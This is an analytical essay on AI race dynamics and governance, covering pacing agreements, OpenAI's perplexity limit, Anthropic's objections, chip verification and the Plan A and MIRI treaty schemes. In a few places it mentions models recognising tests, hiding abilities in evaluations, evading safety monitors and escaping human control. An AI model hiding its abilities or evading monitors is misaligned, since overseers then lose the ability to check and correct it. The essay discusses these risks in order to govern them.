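Companies A and B each get 4 if both go slowly and 2 if both race. A company that races alone wins the market but runs more risk, so it gets 3 instead of 4, while the company that goes slowly gets nothing. If A thinks B will go slowly with probability p, going slowly is worth 4p to A and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so A should go slowly only if p is above two-thirds. Two companies that both want to slow down will still race if each is only 60 per cent sure that the other will go slowly. Game theorists call this a coordination game. It resembles the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where racing and pacing are both possible.

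Announcing good intentions does not solve the problem, because a company that plans to race also gains if its rival slows down and would make the same announcement.

The problem is harder if racing alone is worth 5, because each company then does better by racing no matter what the other does. If a binding agreement imposes a 2-point penalty for breaking it, racing alone is worth 3 again, and neither company gains by cheating while the other complies.

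An agreement may work without a formal penalty if companies can observe each other's compliance. Suppose an agreement runs for a year and a company that complies gets a payoff of 4 a month, or 48 in total. A company that cheats from the start gets 5 a month until its rival notices, then 2 a month while both race. It comes out ahead only if the cheating stays hidden for more than eight months. But a fixed end date weakens the agreement, because a company can cheat in the last few months, when its rival has little time to respond. The eight-month threshold is also too lenient when the top companies are at most a few months apart, since a shorter period of secret progress could decide the race.

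### What a leader can offer

The leader has more to offer in a deal than a company far behind, which has little to bargain with because the leader can ignore it. Karnofsky expected deals to become easier once it was clear which company would build transformative AI first.

A cautious leader gives up the least by sharing safety methods, but offering them gives it little bargaining power. It wants its rivals to use them anyway, so it can't convincingly threaten to withhold them.

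Equity can reduce a rival's enmity, because a rival that owns part of the leader loses less when the leader wins. In Armstrong's model, the leader can choose a safety level of up to its lead divided by the rival's enmity. With a lead of 0.2, reducing the rival's enmity from 1 to 0.25 would raise the leader's maximum safety level from 0.2 to 0.8. The rival has to hold the leader's shares for this to work, because the limit depends on the rival's enmity, not the leader's.

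The leader could also give a follower access to its system, so that the follower has something to sell while it holds back its own system. But the follower could use that access to speed up its research, or train its next model on the system's outputs.

In an agreement to slow down, the leader's own restraint probably matters most. A follower that slows down while the leader continues will fall further behind, so it has little reason to agree unless the leader slows down too.

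### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, reproduced in the AI policy archive ETO AGORA, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The company feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

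OpenAI's promise to stop competing with another project and help it instead could benefit a careful leader a great deal, by removing a competitor and adding that competitor's staff and computers to the leader's own. But OpenAI left itself to judge whether the other project was safe enough and close enough to success, and it would have had to admit that a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy. The promise also assumed that one project would stand out, and it gave little guidance for when several companies are close together.

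Euronews (2026) noted that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before continuing. This forecast does not specify what would trigger such collaboration or commit OpenAI to stop competing. Altman also promised to be open about how and why the company's principles change, but the document does not explain why the earlier promise to step aside is missing.

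### From joint testing to mergers

Joint safety work requires much less of competitors. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on how to evaluate the most capable models, and to look for holes in the models' safety arguments by the time anyone first uses them (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Altman says companies have already agreed, under an accord with the White House, to establish safety standards and best practices. Joint testing does not slow anyone down by itself, but it lets companies see how careful their rivals are. That could raise a company's confidence in a rival from 60 per cent to above the two-thirds it needs.

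In a conditional pause, a company promises to stop if its rivals do. This protects it from being the only one to slow down, but if every company waits for the others, none of them stops. Someone has to state the condition precisely and explain how the others can check it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for slower progress so that work on preventing harm could keep up, and proposed a three-step plan. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, points out that Anthropic committed only to the first step, admitting embedded evaluators, and that the other two were requests to everyone else.

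A merger ends the race between two companies. But if the top two merged, the third would become their main rival, and it might be only a month or two behind. A merger also concentrates power. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says competition drives progress and helps prevent such concentration.

### The antitrust obstacle

Agreements between rivals to hold back their products raise suspicion under competition law because they usually leave customers with worse products or higher prices. A joint pause for safety looks much the same from outside. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of coordinating to slow AI development, which could have harmed their paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

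AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep out competitors. Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

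The two requests are compatible, since a company that wants everyone to slow down could reasonably accept either a law or an agreement. But the suspicion has some basis. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and argue for structuring safety talks without one until Washington takes the lead.

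The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for everything they want to do. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests, with several routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. For example, companies can ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a planned agreement. Sharing test methods should be fairly easy to defend. Delaying products together would be harder, and in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks contributors whether the law should treat such delays as ordinary safety cooperation or give them special protection.

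Alternatively, each company could adopt the same public limit on its own. This avoids a signed contract, but a court might still infer an agreement from what the companies said to one another. It seems better for officials to approve one narrow agreement, tied to a published safety test, than to grant a broad exemption or rely on an unspoken understanding. Companies could then agree on a limit without also being allowed to discuss prices and customers.

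### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

To agree on a limit, companies need a way to measure how capable a model is. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that come next. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, as if the model had been choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. A better model might assign 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.5. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.92 for the second, and call it log-perplexity or, when they measure it after the first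 stage of training, pretraining loss.

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports some of OpenAI's published scores. The last two columns of the table show these scores converted, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
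| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

The differences look small, but Pachocki writes that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear below 0.8. He does not know which abilities will come next. He also expects models to become better at recognising tests and harder to audit with current methods. He therefore argues that developers should commit to a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

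A limit in this range would soon matter. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the new rate, compared with nearly three years at the old one.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned the suggestion into a general call to other developers. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should make the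 same commitment. They argued that careful companies need shared rules to avoid being left behind, and said that OpenAI's own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the essay as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes what OpenAI has promised so far. But OpenAI did give its competitors useful information by publishing its scores, which a company interested only in publicity could have left out.

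### Anthropic's figures and objections

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he thought loss by itself was a poor basis for a limit.

His main objection is that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Faisal (2026) gives the figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

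| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, makes a similar point about a longer period. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came almost three years apart but differed little in pretraining, so a limit just beyond GPT-4 would have stopped very little of OpenAI's progress in those years.

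Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat easily. As 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains, a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. If companies limited only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's models practise on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

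A limit on loss could still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their capability scores rose about half as fast (plausibly 35 to 75 per cent as fast) as those of the best open-weight models overall. If this also held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result would hold for them, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would work harder on everything else.

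Models from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If one model gives a word a probability of 1/4 as a single token, its perplexity is 4. If another splits the word into two tokens and gives each 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although both models predicted the word equally well. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for, which is probably right, since developers can measure loss per character instead. Developers would also need to test on the same text. OpenAI tested on its own code, and Kaplan warns that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

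Kaplan would instead track a model's capability score after all training, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research, with embedded auditors checking the results. These measures track the danger more directly than loss does, but they are harder to measure precisely, partly because a model may hide its abilities in a test. Loss is a single number that developers can calculate in the same way for every model. It would probably be sensible to combine the measures and require a company to stop when any one of them passed its limit, so that it could not avoid stopping by gaming just one.

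None of these measures stops companies from improving their methods while they wait. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that companies would keep developing better algorithms during a pause, and that a thief who stole them could end the pause overnight. He prefers limits on computing power or compulsory delays before companies use new models. However, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, far fewer than outsiders had estimated, so a computing limit based on those estimates would have been much too loose.

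### What would make a limit hold

Every additional party makes agreement harder. In the first payoff table, a company needed to be two-thirds sure that its one rival would go slowly. If there are five companies and any one of them can spoil the agreement by racing, each must be just over 90 per cent sure that each of the other four will go slowly, assuming their choices are independent. With ten companies, the figure is about 96 per cent. Starting with two or three companies is easier, but it leaves more competitors outside the agreement.

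Those outsiders limit how long the members can wait, and only governments can bind a company that refuses to join. In October, the best Chinese model was about four months behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best models with released weights were about nine months behind. If the members stopped at a limit and the outsiders kept their usual pace, the first outsider would reach that limit in about four months. A realistic agreement would need terms for what happens then. It could let members resume when an outsider comes within a month or two of them, which would protect their position but also let the least cautious outsider decide when the pause ends.

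Members also need a way to check one another's unreleased models, since a company could stop releasing products but keep developing models in secret. An outside evaluator inside each company could hold a secret test text, run it on every large model and report only whether the model had crossed the limit. The test would detect a breach without telling competitors how the company trains its models. It would not detect research on better algorithms, so the evaluator would also have to examine how the company uses its computers and staff.

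The kind of limit affects which companies want to sign an agreement, and when. A fixed ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets followers catch up, so the leader loses its whole lead and a follower gains by not signing until it reaches the ceiling. When the ceiling rises, all the companies start level, which is the most dangerous position in Armstrong's model. A compulsory delay, such as Amodei's proposal to wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research, slows companies more evenly and roughly preserves their order. Leaders will prefer a delay, but followers may reasonably complain that it protects the leaders.

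One remedy for late signing is an agreement that takes effect only when every named company has signed. No company can then benefit from the others' restraint before signing, but the last to sign can demand concessions or block the whole agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic, which held the top two places on the index in November, could avoid that veto by starting without Google and letting their agreement lapse if Google had not joined within, say, three months. They could also threaten to withhold their best safety tools from non-members, though a cautious company would be reluctant to follow through.

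## Monitoring and enforcement by states

An agreement between companies cannot stop a developer that refuses to sign, or one that signs and cheats in secret. Governments could stop either one, but they would first have to locate the developer's chips, find out what they are used for, and judge whether the resulting system is dangerous.

### Finding the chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to track than researchers or code. Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip, which costs tens of thousands of dollars.

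Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how to estimate a site's capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment, combined with permits and hardware specifications. But satellites will not detect a group of 16 chips, which needs only about 22 kilowatts.

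The scale of smuggling shows how well governments track chips today. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. The range is wide because indictments and press investigations account for only about 300,000. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) relays a report that the US government believed the Chinese developer DeepSeek had a data centre full of restricted Nvidia chips, but was unsure how it got them. Inspectors with access to factory and customer records should be able to track chips much better, but near-complete tracking looks unrealistic without Chinese cooperation.

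A leading developer can declare its own chips and let inspectors practise on its sites. Its models could also compare customs records, electricity use and satellite images to find buildings worth inspecting.

### Checking what the chips do

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists four ways to check a developer's claims: human audits, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that confirms what a developer did, and protection for whistleblowers. Checking is difficult because a developer will not show its code and weights to a rival country's inspectors.

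*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a way round this. Devices on the data centre's network cables record its traffic. The owner keeps the full records but gives the inspector a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that would no longer match if the owner changed the records. Later the inspector picks some records at random. The owner enters them into a secure computer, which repeats the calculations and reports only what the two sides agreed to reveal, such as whether the work matched the owner's declaration.

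Random checks can catch a secret training run even when inspectors examine only a small share of the records. If they examine 1 per cent of all records and the run appears in 500 records, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. If the run appears in only 50 records, the chance is about 39 per cent. Random checks are therefore much better at finding a big training run than a small experiment.

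The verification equipment isn't ready, and a leading developer could help build it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a leading project set up a team to develop verification technology. AI could write much of the software and look for ways to cheat it. Chinese inspectors would have little reason to trust a device designed by an American company's model, so the developer should publish the designs and let each country build its own copies and use its own AI to look for flaws in them.

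Toolmakers also need to know which claims to verify. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* asks companies and governments which claims matter most. One candidate is that the model running on certain chips is the one that passed an agreed set of tests. A developer could try verifying this in one of its own data centres now, without a treaty.

Inspectors can measure how much computation went into training a model more reliably than they can judge whether it is dangerous, because models can recognise tests and may hide abilities. A limit on training computation avoids that judgement, but it also blocks large models that would have been safe. A leading developer can help governments use more precise limits by giving evaluators its tests and deliberately misaligned models to try them on.

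### The Plan A chip agreement

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, contains the most detailed public scheme. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, explains how their agreement is meant to work even if each country expects the other to cheat.

The two governments first take joint control of new chips. The few companies that can design them and the few factories that can make them are nearly all in the United States, China or places under their influence. The factories may sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries check that they comply.

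The governments then look for existing chips. Most are in huge data centres, and customer records help trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would locate 98.5 per cent of them. Finally, the governments move all the chips they control to licensed data centres, called whitesites, where each country can audit the other's work. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the necessary monitoring technology is one to two years away.

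Companies can still train models at the whitesites, up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same pace. Customers' conversations stay private, but developers must publish their research. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

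### What the hidden chips could do

The governments would still have to worry about the missing 1.5 per cent. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's detailed estimate that, if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could probably hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection.

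That is a small share but a lot of computing power. If each H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 1.5 million of them could in principle do 10²⁶ calculations in under a day. That is ten times the training computation above which the EU presumes a model is among the most capable.

Astral Codex Ten reports that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive military advantage. Developing better models takes many experiments as well as one large training run. In a discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the scenario's team estimates that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading companies had before the agreement.

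Suppose the speed of research rises with the square root of computing power. A thirtieth of the computing power would then make research about 5.5 times slower. The covert project would need 11 years if the leading companies were two years from an intelligence explosion when the agreement began, but only 5.5 years if they were one year away. Starting the agreement earlier therefore gains much more time.

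Better algorithms could remove this protection. If they cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, they would make up for a thirtyfold shortage of computation in about three years. Plan A tries to prevent this by slowing progress in algorithms and letting legal projects advance mainly by adding chips, which a covert project cannot easily copy. But the rule that developers must publish their research undermines this effort, because the covert project can read the research too.

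The team estimates about a 10 per cent chance that a covert project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50 per cent chance that the agreement collapses or seriously weakens by then. If the agreement starts in 2029 and the yearly risk is constant, that risk is about 6 per cent a year, and the agreement would have only a one-in-five chance of lasting 25 years. Political collapse therefore limits how long the agreement lasts more than hidden chips do. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the nuclear arms treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years.

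A collapse could also leave the world worse off than before. Legal data centres would have kept growing, so the two countries might resume racing with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Kokotajlo suggests giving each country a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or having each country build them where the other could destroy them without attacking the builder's homeland, with American sites in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

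A kill switch for data centres would probably become unacceptable once much of the economy ran on them. It would also be an attractive target for hackers. *Additional research for Plan A* considers a variant that limits the number of chips instead of progress in algorithms. This would leave less computing power to race with.

### A treaty to stop earlier

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes halting dangerous progress instead of slowing it. The institute has long argued that superintelligence built with current methods would probably destroy humanity.

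| | Plan A | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Delay superintelligence until about 2040 | Halt progress towards it, possibly for decades |
| Main limit | A rising ceiling on capability | No training runs above 10²⁴ calculations |
| Chips outside monitored sites | Illegal, but about 1.5% may stay hidden | No group larger than 16 H100-equivalents |
| Research | Developers publish it | Governments ban work that advances general AI or weakens verification |
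| Oversight | Each country regulates its own companies and audits the other's | A council, initially the United States and China |

Under the treaty, runs using between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would not be controlled. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The chips that might stay hidden under Plan A could perform 10²⁴ in about 11 minutes. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

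They would ban some research because limits on computation become less effective as algorithms improve. They cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would fall below the upper threshold in about four years and below the lower one in about eight. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could enforce the ban through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.

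AI progress over the past year has weakened the proposal. Scher and colleagues say that governments must halt AI development before anyone trains a system that can cause catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, because otherwise they would also have to control how people use existing models, which is more invasive. AI already speeds up research at Anthropic substantially, and anyone can download GLM-5.3's weights and use them to find ways into computer systems. An agreement would probably need some of those controls now.

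The treaty also lets countries keep their chips, so a government that openly broke it could quickly start a large training run. If countries dismantled their chips and factories instead, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, which would give others time to respond. Scher and colleagues rejected this option partly because it would be even harder to agree on. They concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government has the political will for the treaty they propose, and that it would give up America's lead.

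### Objections to both schemes

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to critics who see any control over chips as a step towards a surveillance state. It argues that Plan A mainly covers specialised chips costing about $40,000, so nobody would need a licence for a laptop, and that combining hundreds of ordinary chips to replace one specialised chip is very inefficient. This answer is convincing only while algorithms remain inefficient. If they keep improving, ordinary computers could eventually train dangerous models, and governments would have to choose between monitoring those computers and abandoning the agreement.

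For this reason, a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to restrict the spread of new algorithms. The project answered that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge risks, though it was open to stricter rules if people could reduce that drawback. Another participant asked what would keep the deal stable if both governments secretly held an algorithm so efficient that either could run superintelligence unnoticed, a problem that neither scheme handles well.

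China may also refuse a deal that keeps it permanently behind, while the United States insists on staying ahead. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* treats this as a serious obstacle but notes that many deals looked impossible until circumstances changed. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. The AI Futures Project gives Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance.

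Both schemes also have to include other countries eventually. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

### Acting on a breach

Karnofsky suggested that if safe AI systems could not contain dangerous ones, governments might have to suppress dangerous projects anywhere in the world, through sanctions, cyberattacks or the threat of military force. Under the draft treaty, countries would similarly start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting a project.

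Sanctions can work against a country that still needs to import chips, but they are usually too slow against one that already has them. Cyberattacks are faster. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian nuclear centrifuges, but it only delayed the programme. A military strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war as catastrophic as the accident it was meant to prevent.

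Suppose a government is 60 per cent sure that a site houses a forbidden project, that such a project would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that an attack would stop it half the time. Attacking would reduce the risk of catastrophe by

0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 6 percentage points.

The attack makes sense only if it has less than a 6 per cent chance of starting an equally terrible war. If the government were only 20 per cent sure, the limit would be 2 per cent. Good monitoring therefore matters even to a government willing to use force. A company that supplies the evidence has a duty to explain how that evidence could be wrong.

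Karnofsky also worried that warnings could make governments race to build AI. An official who hears that AI could overthrow a government may believe that it is that powerful but doubt that it would escape human control, and conclude that his country must build it first. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement raised the related problem that a government might take over its AI companies if it were convinced that superintelligence is near, but would have no reason to make a deal with China if it were not.

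A developer can reduce this danger by giving governments evidence that its own staff cannot reliably control the system, along with a specific proposal for mutual limits. It would also help, where security permits, to give American and Chinese officials the evidence at about the same time, so that neither side thinks the other has a head start.

### What governments agreed to in 2026

International declarations in 2026 did little to give states monitoring and enforcement powers. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that on 21 September leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI. France did not sign, but it hosted a meeting on 9 November that produced a separate declaration.

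The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and calls for urgent results on incident reporting and verification. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing "where appropriate", but the declaration sets no shared risk limits or deadlines. The French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak to be effective.

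The Government of the Netherlands classes the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) as a diplomatic statement. It commits its signatories politically to cooperate but does not require anyone to accept inspectors, declare chips or stop a training run. The United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the talks. If the signatories produce common evaluations, these could still help governments judge dangerous systems.

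On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His appeal is not binding because a secretary-general cannot impose obligations on member states.

Britain wants to take international AI rules to the G20 in 2027, as Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is a proposal for negotiation and does not yet bind even Britain. Unlike the Paris signatories, the G20 includes both the United States and China. Britain could use its presidency to propose a small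 joint trial of verification equipment. A trial would require much less trust than a limit on AI, and it would show whether the equipment works before a limit depends on it.

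## Handing the system to a government or an international body

Inspectors can check what a company does with a powerful system, but the company still owns it and decides how to use it. A cautious developer could instead hand the weights to a government or international organisation, or let that body decide how people may use them.

The simplest reason to hand over the system is legitimacy. Nobody elected the directors of an AI company, and a wrong decision about deployment could harm people who never dealt with the company. A state can also help protect the weights from foreign intelligence agencies, which companies probably cannot do alone, and it can order domestic rivals to stop. A publicly funded project could delay deployment without losing customers, although military leaders may push for early deployment as hard as investors would.

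Authority over rivals is probably the most valuable of these. In the earlier example, the company's best choice left a total risk of 18.5 per cent, mostly because other developers' systems still carried a 16 per cent risk. Suppose the company gives its system to a less careful government. The action risk doubles from 3 to 6 per cent, but the government regulates other developers and halves the risk from their systems to 8 per cent. The total risk falls to 13.5 per cent. The government might also use the system to seize permanent power. If that would be as bad as the other catastrophes, the transfer is still worthwhile as long as the chance of it is below about 6 per cent. But if the dangerous rivals are abroad and the government cannot stop them, the total rises to 21 per cent even without an abuse of power.

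### Five forms of public control

| Form | Who holds the weights | Who decides on use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government access and veto | The company | The company, unless the government objects | Either of them |
| Contract | The company, sometimes with a copy on government computers | The government, within agreed terms | The government, or the company by withdrawing service it still controls |
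| Nationalisation | The government | The government | The government, or courts and legislators it obeys |
| National project | A state-controlled body that joins several companies | Officials, probably with company leaders | The government |
| International body | The body, or its members jointly | Members, by vote | Whoever the treaty names |

Giving the government a veto changes the least. The government tests a model before release and can block it, but the company still has to earn money from the model. A contract lets officials use the system, and once they run a copy on their own secure computers, the company may not know what they do with it.

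A state that nationalised the developer would acquire everything the company owns, but the staff could resign, and without them the weights would soon be out of date. An American president would also probably need authorisation from Congress, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952, during the Korean War, that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives presidents narrower powers to direct what companies supply.

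A national project would end the race between the companies that joined it. If all the leading American developers joined, the nearest rival would be about four months behind instead of one month. The project could use that time for safety work. But it would rely on only one safety team's judgement, and nobody else would have a comparable model to help catch that team's mistakes.

### The IAEA, CERN and Intelsat

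The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its great advantage as a model is that it asks little of governments. They keep their reactors, and nearly all have accepted some inspection. An AI agency that asked as little would leave the deployment decision with the developer. The IAEA also cannot stop a determined government. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

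CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, lets countries share machines that few of them could afford alone. A similar AI laboratory could give smaller countries access to frontier research and let scientists work on safety without having to sell a product. But CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Publication endangers nobody in particle physics, but a laboratory with transformative AI would have to keep its most important results secret, and its members' armed forces would want them.

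Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that CERN and the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, are both poor guides because artificial general intelligence would have mainly commercial uses. It instead recommends Intelsat, which countries founded in 1964 to build and own a global satellite communications system. Members invested in Intelsat and shared its revenue. Intelsat is the best evidence that countries can jointly run a commercially and strategically important technology, even with the United States holding most of the votes at first.

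A member of an international AI project that copied the weights of a transformative system might be able to use them to dominate the other members, which no member of Intelsat could do with its satellites. A comment under *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argues that preventing the technology from spreading would be hard, if not impossible, in a project with many members, and that this alone might make such a project undesirable.

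### A single multinational project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the Intelsat idea into a detailed plan, which it describes as a work in progress. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to chip production. All members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to do the work.

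The strongest argument for the plan is that it combines a monopoly, which lets the project slow down, with limits on any one country's power. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, so it could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the model or whether to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States alone, or any four founders together, could block such a decision.

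The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent. Countries in good standing would receive 10 per cent, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and votes were divided in proportion to the other shares, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, enough for a two-thirds majority on its own. To prevent this, the treaty would have to fix the American share of votes at 52 per cent. The requirement for six founders to agree is a more dependable check.

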